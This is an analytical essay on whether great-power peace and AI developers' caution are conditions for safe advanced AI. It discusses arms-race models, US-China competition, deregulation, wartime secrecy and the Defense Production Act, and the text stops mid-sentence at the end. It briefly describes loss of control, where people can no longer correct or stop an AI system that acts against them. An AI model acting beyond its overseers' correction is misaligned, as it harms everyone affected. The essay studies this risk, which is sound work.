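# Arms races, world order and the caution of AI developers as conditions for safe AI

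## The argument and its terms

Most researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, ask what a developer must do to make a powerful system safe. Some writers also ask what the world around the developer must be like. On their view, a developer can build very capable AI safely only if it has time to test, repair and, if necessary, wait, and it has that time only while there is peace between the great powers and caution among the leading developers. The great powers are the states able to fight a major war against any other, today chiefly the United States, China and Russia. The leading developers are the companies or state projects that build the most capable systems at a given time. Caution here means accepting delay or expense for safety in ways an outsider can observe, for example by testing longer, holding back a release or pausing training.

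Both conditions hold in part today, and either could fail in the next twenty years. The argument that ties them to the safety of AI has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A race makes developers less careful.
2. A major war would start such a race, or sharpen one already under way.
3. Such a war within twenty years is likely enough to matter.
4. The caution of today's leading developers may lapse even without a war.
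5. So the date at which developers build advanced AI affects how safe it is.

A major war is one in which great powers fight each other directly. An arms race is a build-up in which each rival speeds up because it fears the other's gains.

The first three premises form a chain. War matters to this argument only if it would start or worsen a race, and a race matters only if it makes developers careless, so anyone who rejects one of these premises can disregard war. The fourth premise is independent of them. A company might give up its caution in peacetime because investors lose patience or a competitor catches up, so a reader who thinks a great-power war very unlikely could still reach the conclusion.

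The argument concludes that it matters when advanced AI arrives, but leaves open whether an early or a late date is better. Concluding that earlier is safer also requires that the two conditions are more likely to decay than to improve, and that their decay raises the danger faster than new knowledge about safety lowers it. The twenty years are used to test the argument and are not a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many now expect it within a decade, in which case both conditions have less time to fail.

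### Advanced AI, alignment and loss of control

Advanced AI means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Researchers usually call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though they set different thresholds for it. Rendall and colleagues compare it with "the most competent humans". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Superintelligence could follow advanced AI quickly, because AI systems that do research could speed up the building of their successors, but nobody has shown how quickly.

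Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, lists reasons to expect it to be hard. Intelligence alone does not give a system good goals, and programmers can specify a trivial goal far more easily than a complex and valuable one. He also argues that careless developers may finish a race earlier because they only need to work out how to build a superintelligence, while careful ones must also work out how to align it. He compares this to fusion, which engineers used in hydrogen bombs in the 1950s but still have not used in a power station. The comparison is loose, since a power station is a different machine from a bomb, whereas alignment work may also make an AI system more useful and so help a developer compete.

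Loss of control, the main worry of the writers discussed here, is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to superintelligence. Two of them, being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war, are familiar from earlier arms races. The third, loss of control, is new, and if it happens, the country that "wins" the race loses along with everyone else.

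### Risk factors, transition risk and accumulating risk

Much of the literature concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A risk factor makes such a catastrophe more likely, though it may not cause one itself. The *Existential risk factor* entry in the wiki on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's website, uses the term "security factor" for something that makes a catastrophe less likely. Peace and developer caution would both be security factors if the premises are right.

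Writers on the subject also distinguish transition risks from accumulating risks. A transition risk arises from a single change, such as the first launch of a superintelligent system, and its size does not generally depend on how long the change takes. An accumulating risk comes from staying in a vulnerable condition and grows with every year spent in it. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* entry gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody does anything to deflect asteroids.

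A calculation illustrates the second kind. If the yearly hazard, the chance that the event happens in any one year, is *h*, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>. *Great power conflict*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years, which gives a hazard of roughly 2% a year and a chance of about 33% over twenty years. The formula assumes that the hazard stays constant and that one year does not influence the next, which 80,000 Hours calls a very simple model.

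The argument joins the two kinds of risk. War between great powers is an accumulating risk, the launch of superintelligence carries a transition risk, and premises 1 and 2 make the size of the transition risk depend on whether war has already come. Suppose the transition risk is *s* while conditions are good and a larger figure, *w*, after they have broken down. A developer who launches in year *n* then runs an expected risk of

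*s* + (*w* − *s*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

With invented values of 5% for *s* and 15% for *w*, and the 2% hazard, the expected risk is 5% today and about 8.3% in twenty years, so waiting raises the risk if nothing else changes. But alignment research should lower both *s* and *w*, and if it halved them over the twenty years, the expected risk would fall to about 4.2%. The formula also treats a breakdown as permanent, but wars end, and the order after a war might be more or less cooperative than the one before it.

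### Where the parts come from

Two parts of the argument come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the first is the effect of a race. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading-group guide to the part of the book on collaboration, describes several projects that are close to building AI. The first to finish will gain a great deal, so all of them sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom sketched a model in which a team's performance is its capability minus a penalty for the precautions it takes. The rivals are "projects" or "teams", and the mechanism can operate without a war.

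The same guide includes early doubts from Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality, because safety and capability may not trade off against each other. Customers might reward careful firms, and if AI develops towards systems that work closely with people over long periods, a system might have to be safe to be useful. Brundage thought AI was already in a race. His point challenges the first premise, since a race would make developers more careful if the more reliable product won.

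Bostrom's second contribution is the distinction between step risk and state risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord called step risk "transition risk". Bostrom used the distinction to argue for patience. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the guide to an earlier part of the same chapter, he judged the risks of remaining in a world without superintelligence to be low compared with the risk of creating it. On that view, a slower approach adds little risk and allows more time for safety work. The five-part argument complicates this conclusion, because a risk that is small in itself, such as the yearly chance of a major war, can still do harm by making the later transition worse.

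Great-power war entered the discussion as a risk factor through Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of threats to humanity's future. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 6, a figure cited at the top of 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Even a war that came nowhere near killing everyone could add to that total by worsening the other dangers. 80,000 Hours later suggested that tense relations could do the same without a war, by leading countries to neglect safety in order to develop a technology faster.

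McAleese brought war and the timing of AI into the same essay. His question was whether an earlier or a later superintelligence would leave humanity with less existential risk in total, and his answer turns mostly on how AI risk compares with the risk from other technologies. War appears in a short passage on "other factors", next to genetic enhancement of human intelligence and cheap surplus computing power. He makes these claims there:

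- A war is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by itself, but a war between great powers could still be likely this century and could raise other risks, AI risk among them.
- International cooperation, and the policy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, might require a peaceful climate. War or worsening relations could make coordination much harder.
- A breakdown in relations might increase technological competition between nations, and that competition could increase AI risk.
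- It would probably be desirable to keep relations friendly, or to put strategies that need much cooperation into effect while peace lasts.

McAleese adds in his conclusions that a worse political climate would make it harder to agree on avoiding arms races. He hedges nearly all of these statements with "might" or "could". He estimates how much each year of alignment research might lower AI risk, but not how much a war would raise it. He sets no twenty-year horizon, and he does not argue that leading developers will stop being cautious or that war is a reason to build superintelligence sooner. He therefore supports a weak form of the argument's second premise and touches on the first and third.

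### Who leads in late 2026

AI systems now do some expert work at a very high level. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a recent report by the start-up Physical Superintelligence that its research system, which runs an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a conjecture about the power of quantum computers that had been open since 2008. The system had a complete proof during the third day of its run, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Mathematics suits such systems because a computer can check the answer, which it cannot do for most intellectual work. People still dispute whether any current system counts as advanced AI in the sense used here, though Rendall and colleagues cite a few writers who think it has already arrived. The leading companies are American, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta trying to catch up. Their main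 foreign challengers are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds it unclear who is ahead and puts any lead at "a small number of months". The historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the second. American politicians and executives talk of a race, and in 2024 a congressional commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, but they do not think China yet appears determined to race to superintelligence.

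This is why the second premise reads "start or sharpen". If Ferguson is right, the superpowers are already racing and a war could only intensify the race, so it would add less damage than if governments had been holding back. If China has so far stayed out of a race to superintelligence, a war could change much more.

### Two conclusions that people confuse

Someone who accepts that it matters when advanced AI is built may advise building it soon, while conditions are good, or protecting those conditions so that the date matters less.

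Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives some support to the case for building soon. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and for many settings of his models the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also notes that geopolitical escalation around that time would make waiting more harmful. But the urgency in his models comes mainly from deaths from disease and ageing, which a successful superintelligence might prevent, and he counts only the interests of people now alive. When he posted the paper to a discussion forum, he stressed that judging the best timeline all things considered would require weighing other important factors. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position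 he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A developer who hurries because others may soon stop being careful also has less time for testing, and its rivals will see it speeding up, which could start the race it hoped to avoid.

McAleese's remarks on war point towards protecting the conditions for safe AI. He lists maintaining international peace, but not speeding up AI research, among the actions that would probably help across a wide range of scenarios. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety first, both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, went further in October 2025 and called for a moratorium on superintelligence. Critics reply that each state would have an incentive to break such an agreement even if all would be better off keeping it. The game-theoretic paper *Are we Doomed to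 an AI Race?* (2026) disputes this and derives conditions under which a moratorium serves a state's own interest.

Trying to protect the two conditions can also fail. Nobody can promise twenty years of peace, and Bostrom lists ways a pause might backfire, such as by moving the work to less cooperative states or drawing governments' attention to the technology's military value. There are also choices besides the two pieces of advice. A government could work for peace and careful development while leaving the pace of AI alone. Which advice is better depends on how fast safety research lowers the risk compared with how fast the two conditions worsen, and on whether anyone can slow that worsening.

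## What an AI arms race is and how it reduces safety

In an arms race, each rival speeds up because it fears the other's gains. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes quantitative arms races, in which states build up weapons of a kind they already have, from qualitative ones, in which they compete to be first with a new technology. An AI arms race would be mainly qualitative, which matters for safety because a new technology can harm people while its makers are still learning how it works. The paper gives the example of an anthrax leak from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed people outside the programme.

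A rough test for an arms race between states is whether each would slow down if it knew that the other had stopped. An army that replaces old equipment on its normal schedule is modernising, not racing, because it would do so even if no rival did. Countries may race to adopt AI, in the sense of spreading it quickly through their offices, factories and hospitals, but many can succeed at once, since better hospitals in one country do not threaten another. Firms that compete for customers also hurry and watch each other, but a firm that loses usually loses sales, while a state that loses an arms race may fear for its independence. A government can also make every firm on its territory follow the same safety rule, but no authority can do that to rival states.

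The test is hard for outsiders to apply to AI. The same model can serve customers and a defence ministry, so a government watching a rival's AI industry grow cannot easily tell whether the growth is commercial or preparation for conflict.

### The security dilemma

That uncertainty feeds the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict. Suppose one country funds a large AI project only because it worries that another may do so. The second country sees the project, can't tell why it was funded, and starts its own. The first then takes this as proof that it was right to worry. The dilemma depends on this kind of misreading. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay in the AI Prospects newsletter, describes how one side sees aggression in what the other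 considers reasonable hedging.

Fear can drive a race even when the rival is far behind. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his stock of long-range missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to discourage the Americans from competing, but the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built faster. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 of these missiles to its own 40, yet it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

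### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

These examples show how races start, but they do not show why racers would accept a risk that also threatens themselves. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model to answer that. It works as follows:

1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
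2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works.

Enmity, *e*, is how much worse a rival's success is for a team than its own. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so when the maximum capability, *μ*, is large, skill mostly decides the race and recklessness helps little.

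Now take two teams that know each other's capability. Call the leader's lead Δ and its safety level *s*. If the other team, the laggard, accepts defeat, the leader's system works with probability *s*, and the laggard can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, it must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Its system then works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, and that is what it can expect. So the laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

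*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e* (its lead divided by the enmity), capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6, and the chance of a disaster is 40%. The laggard's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it accepts defeat (0.6 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.6 − 0.3). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the laggard could expect 0.4 by accepting defeat and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake. If enmity rose to 1, as it might in a war between the teams' countries, the leader's safety would fall to 0.3 and the chance of a disaster would rise to 70%. The teams' skills and the leader's temperament would be the same, but the leader would take more risk because the laggard would risk more to stop it.

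The result also implies that a race does no harm when the leader's lead is at least as large as the enmity, because the leader can then choose total safety however fast its rival develops AI.

### More teams and more information

Capabilities are random in the model, so one can also ask how dangerous a race is before anyone knows who leads. Armstrong and colleagues work this out for three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. Their formulas give these chances of a disaster when *μ* is 2:

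| | No capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams both raise the risk here. More surprisingly, so does knowing where the teams stand. A team that knows it is level with a rival also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. A team without this knowledge cannot tell whether a cut would help, and it would take on the extra risk for nothing if it was going to win anyway. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from true information.

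Two of these patterns have exceptions. Extra teams can make the race slightly safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Openness can also be safer than secrecy when skill matters less and enmity is moderate. With *μ* at 1, enmity at 0.5 and two teams, the risk is 42% if both capabilities are known and 56% if each team knows only its own.

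These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on a scale that the model sets arbitrarily, and nobody knows how to measure the enmity between two real companies or states in these units. The direction of the effects is more informative than their size, but it also depends on the assumptions that each team makes a single choice and that every increase in safety sets the team back in the race. Brundage doubted the second assumption.

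The model also leaves out some ways in which a race might reduce safety even if no team cuts corners. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), point out that much safety research consists of evaluating the risks of AI systems. When developers hurry from one generation to the next, researchers have less time to study each, and each generation has less time to help with the research. Rendall and colleagues add that a race promotes secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and that it would make the United States and China less able to cooperate on essential safety research. These claims seem plausible, but neither work measures the size of the effects.

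### What later models add and dispute

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues generalise the model to two states and add luck, which depends on a parameter they call decisiveness, *m*. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). With a margin of 0.1, the leading state has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 95% chance if *m* is 30. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original.

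Luck makes both states more careful, because cutting corners then improves their chances of winning very little. It also changes the finding about information. In one example with high enmity (0.9), openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy until decisiveness, which measures how much small leads matter, reaches about 6. Above that, openness is more dangerous. Openness can show rivals that they are far apart, which makes the race safer, or that they are close, which makes it more dangerous, and the second effect is larger only if small leads matter a great deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If both states run risky tests, each controls only part of the danger, and both take less care.

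They see this pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and in 1944 the United States spent 0.4% of its national income on the project. Secrecy and wartime urgency could explain much of this without the model. Still, if the model is right, an AI race should become more dangerous as developers grow surer of what it takes to win.

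Other work disputes that a close race is the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose when to deploy a risky technology as they gradually learn to reduce its dangers. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits until it catches up. But a capable laggard that badly wants to win will risk deploying the technology before it understands it, and in that case closing the gap reduces the shared risk. In the same model, safety research that makes the technology somewhat safer can tempt states to deploy it when they would otherwise have held back.

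An experiment with human players offers some evidence about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in pairs and had them choose each round between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the two preregistered hypotheses. Players did not behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

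In an exploratory analysis of data from 338 players, people were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The finding in the paper's title is less certain. Players who were further ahead took fewer risks after both had played safe, but this result was just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and outside it in another (*p* = 0.113). Reckless players also could not harm their opponents, whereas a loss of control over AI would harm everyone. Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that recklessness spreads from one racer to another.

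### When fear of disaster slows a race

Another dispute concerns how racers weigh a shared disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. A state's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses while its rival continues always loses. This formula omits the cost of a disaster. It therefore describes governments that worry about being dominated now and ignore a possible later loss of control, and racing will always look best to such governments.

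*Racing to the Precipice* includes the harm from a disaster but limits it, so that for a team with the highest enmity a disaster is no worse than a rival's success. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the harm can exceed anything a state could gain by winning. Two states each choose either to pause or to race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends on how far one leads the other, the value of winning and the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence. If both states fear that harm enough, both pause. If they fear it less, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the laggard races on. When the two are nearly level and their fear of disaster is too weak, both race, even if they recognise that this will probably end badly. Real governments have more options than a full pause or a full race, and the 15%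 is a judgement based on surveys of researchers.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh drop the assumption that everyone decides once. Two firms advance until they choose to stop for good, and each step forward adds to the danger for both. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, in some outcomes neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain. If each firm has too little trust that the other is rational, neither ever stops, whatever else they expect.

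This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is often dangerous, because rivals learn different things in the two cases. Knowing that a competitor is close behind tempts a firm to cut corners, while being able to see that a competitor has stopped makes it safe to stop too. Transparency still has a drawback, since a firm that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops may wait for the rival to stop first.

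*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh's second paper (2026), models firms that can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and danger arises only when the best AI system gets ahead of it. If the danger is small, both firms race. If it is large, the leader pauses at some point until safety research or its rival catches up. If it is moderate, the firms can follow either pattern, depending on what they expect of each other. Faster safety research makes pausing easier to sustain. Hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

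Both papers describe profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. States usually have more to hide than companies and fewer ways to check on each other, so the optimistic results may apply to them less well than the pessimistic ones. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a bargain as one way out of a race. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the laggard gives up a particular kind of technology. In the paper's model, such a bargain is sometimes self-enforcing.

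Newer work mostly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

In these models, how much a race reduces developers' caution depends on the conditions. A race is most dangerous when the rivals are hostile, small advantages decide the result, and no one can see whether the others have slowed down. It may do little harm if the leader is far ahead or if everyone fears disaster enough.

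### Are the United States and China racing now?

The two countries certainly compete over AI. The dispute is whether their governments are racing to build advanced AI or superintelligence first.

Plenty of American statements describe AI development as a race. Mateusz, a researcher who wrote on the question for Convergence Analysis, traces the language to a 2020 report in which a House of Representatives committee recommended that the country focus on winning "the AI race". He thinks the claim that the United States must be the first to reach a decisive advantage became prominent only in 2024, through essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. That year the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan-style programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)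 capability". In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

The evidence that China is racing is thinner. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had cited nothing to support its claims about Beijing's intentions. Mateusz found that, as of early 2025, the Chinese Communist Party had not stated a clear view on whether to pursue AI that would let one country dominate the rest. AI was one major priority among many, and the party seemed mostly interested in particular applications. That looks more like a race to adopt AI than an arms race. Since then, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* mentions this as an example that critics of a moratorium use. The announcement weakens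 the claim that nobody in China is trying to build superintelligence, though it does not prove that the government is.

Several scholars reject the claim that there is an AI arms race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) lists a number of them, including Paul Scharre, who wrote *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* (2021), and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called the race "the most dangerous fiction" in a 2025 manuscript. Abiri notes that even such critics accept that the perception of competition shapes policy.

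That concession matters for the first premise because teams in the models respond to what they believe about their rivals, and the German bomb project shows that a mistaken belief can be enough to prompt a response. If American officials think that China is racing, they may tolerate more risk whether or not they are right. Mateusz warns that following the commission's advice could also trigger the race that the commission claimed to be responding to.

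He also questions whether winning would bring the benefits that advocates of racing expect. He argues that the United States is right to race only if decisive AI is possible, the country can build it soon, American dominance would be a good thing, and racing is still the best choice once rivals have reacted. The United States failed to impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. If he is right that a lead in AI would give less control than advocates suppose, losing the race would do less harm, and both sides would have less reason to neglect safety. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, their enmity should be lower than they think.

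The evidence that American companies are racing each other is much stronger. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the call. Each company still has reason to fear that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead, and this would be true even if China had no AI industry. So the first premise does not depend on a race between states, although hostility between governments could make the race between companies worse and harder to stop.

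### The race as an argument against regulation

A race can also weaken safety through politics, because people who believe that their country is in a race may oppose any rule that could slow it down. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that one peril of AI regulation was that China or someone else might make faster progress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual states. The ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, but Congress did not enact it.

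Abiri calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that nations must give up safety oversight to win. He leaves aside whether there really is an arms race and asks whether deregulation would make a country safer if there were one. He thinks it would do so only if three assumptions hold, and he rejects each of them:

- **Speed buys a lasting lead.** Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too fast. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months.
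- **Rules slow innovation considerably.** He argues that well-designed rules often help, because companies invest more readily when they know where they stand. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where one review found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small.
- **Moving faster without safeguards makes a country more secure.** He expects the opposite, with easier cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, wider access to biological weapons in the medium term, and AGI that nobody can control in the long term.

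He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation", in which each country's sprint for advantage leaves all of them more vulnerable.

His first reply is the most open to doubt. A lead of a few months that might be worthless in an ordinary industry may be decisive in AI if the leader can use its systems to speed up its own research. Someone who expects that will not be reassured that the gap is closing, and may want to race harder because of it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a small lead also forces the leader to give up safety, so the narrowing gap is a reason to worry about the race as well as a reason not to race.

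The second reply holds better for some rules than for others. We can learn little from environmental standards for cars about a rule that makes a developer hold back its most capable system for six months, because delay is the purpose of such a rule. Requiring laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA places almost no burden on AI developers and protects the country that adopts it whatever its rivals do, so the race is a poor excuse for not adopting rules of that kind. Rules that slow the most capable systems are harder to defend on Abiri's grounds, because the country that adopts them bears the burden alone and shares the benefit with its rival.

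## How a major war could start an AI arms race

Even in peacetime, politicians use the idea of an AI race to argue against regulation, and a war between great powers would strengthen their case. The second premise is that such a war would start an AI arms race or intensify the current one, probably in steps. The countries at war would become more hostile to each other and have more to lose by waiting. Governments would put money into AI, laboratories would stop sharing results with foreigners, and officials would take over some decisions that companies now make.

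Nobody has seen a major war start an AI arms race, because no great powers have fought each other directly since AI became useful. The evidence comes from models of races, laws that governments could use, the history of the atomic bomb, and smaller wars such as the one in Ukraine.

### Enmity and the cost of delay

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader of an AI race takes fewer precautions when its rival is more hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds that enmity can only raise the risk of disaster, while most other factors can raise or lower it, depending on the rest. If the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to catch up, but Russia might. A country fighting for its survival may think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is the highest level of enmity in the first model.

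War also brings allies together. Britain, Canada and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb in 1943. An alliance that did the same with AI would leave fewer teams in the race, though the remaining teams would be more hostile to each other.

Delay does more harm in wartime. In peacetime, a developer that spends three more months on testing loses some sales and perhaps its lead. In wartime, a president may expect the same delay to cause casualties. *Safety Not Guaranteed* quotes an earlier study's prediction that the danger will be greatest just after AI makes something new possible, such as tracking and targeting, while users are still learning how the system goes wrong. An army can wait until that period is over in peacetime, but has a strong reason not to if it is losing a war.

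Leaders have knowingly accepted risks of this kind before. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, in case a breakdown in communications cut them off from him. He knew that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

War could also make militaries more cautious about adopting AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that a weapon that fails in battle can be a military and political disaster, so commanders may prefer to wait for systems they can predict. That seems right for a targeting system, because soldiers would soon notice its failures. The argument is less reassuring for a much more capable general model, which might perform well for months before it did serious harm.

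### Money and secrecy

Governments spend more in wartime, but the money takes time to have an effect. Military Times' *The Pentagon asked industry how fast it could make more weapons* (2026) reports that the Iran war put heavy pressure on American stocks of air-defence missiles. The United States had about 2,330 Patriot interceptors before the war and between 759 and 827 at the end of July 2026. On 5 August the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, asked companies for plans to speed up production in a memo that listed 16 critical programmes. But the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the newest type of Patriot interceptor takes about 42 months to produce.

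This mobilisation was for missiles, not AI, and a war could even draw money and engineers away from AI towards ordinary weapons. Governments that wanted AI faster would face similar delays, since chip factories and power stations also take years to build. The quickest way to get a better system into service would then be to shorten the testing of an existing one, so a government in a hurry might cut safety work first.

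A war could also reduce competition between companies in the same country. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* describes a little-known section of the Defense Production Act, the main American law for directing industry for national defence. The section lets rival firms coordinate with some protection from antitrust law if the attorney general finds that a defence goal requires it. The Trump administration has used it for makers of munitions and for nuclear energy. AI companies could presumably use the same protection to agree on slower, safer development, which antitrust law might otherwise discourage. In a war, though, the government would more likely want them to share whatever speeds up development.

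Wartime research funding usually brings secrecy. In early 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing their work on nuclear fission, because he feared that German scientists would use it. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, but by 1942 American and British papers on fission had disappeared from the journals. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed this, concluded that the two countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet project. A laboratory that suddenly stops publishing AI research could alarm a rival in the same way.

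American senators have already proposed tighter security around AI work. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill covering companies that have large Pentagon AI contracts and spend heavily on AI research, as well as companies that build on their models. They would have to report how they vet staff and prevent the theft of their models, and tell the Pentagon about any acute risk to national security within 72 hours. The bill was still a proposal when the article appeared.

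Rules like these may make an AI race safer in some respects, because theft can reduce or wipe out a developer's lead and leave it less room for caution. Prompt reports would also tell the government about incidents that a company might prefer to hide. But outside scientists would lose opportunities to work with developers. Today, a foreign researcher who finds a fault in a model can tell its maker, and they can publish a fix for every developer to use. In a war, neither government would be likely to allow that, at least for the most capable systems. Scientists from the two Cold War blocs did not begin regular meetings about nuclear weapons until the first Pugwash conference in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs.

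### What a government could order a laboratory to do

A power that Congress grants for a war may remain long after the war. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, shortly after North Korea invaded South Korea (Schadlow, *Rebooting Defense Production Act*), and the act outlived the Korean War. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the free-market think tank the Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties now use it to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider idea of national defence.

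Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains how it could apply to an AI company. The president has three main powers:

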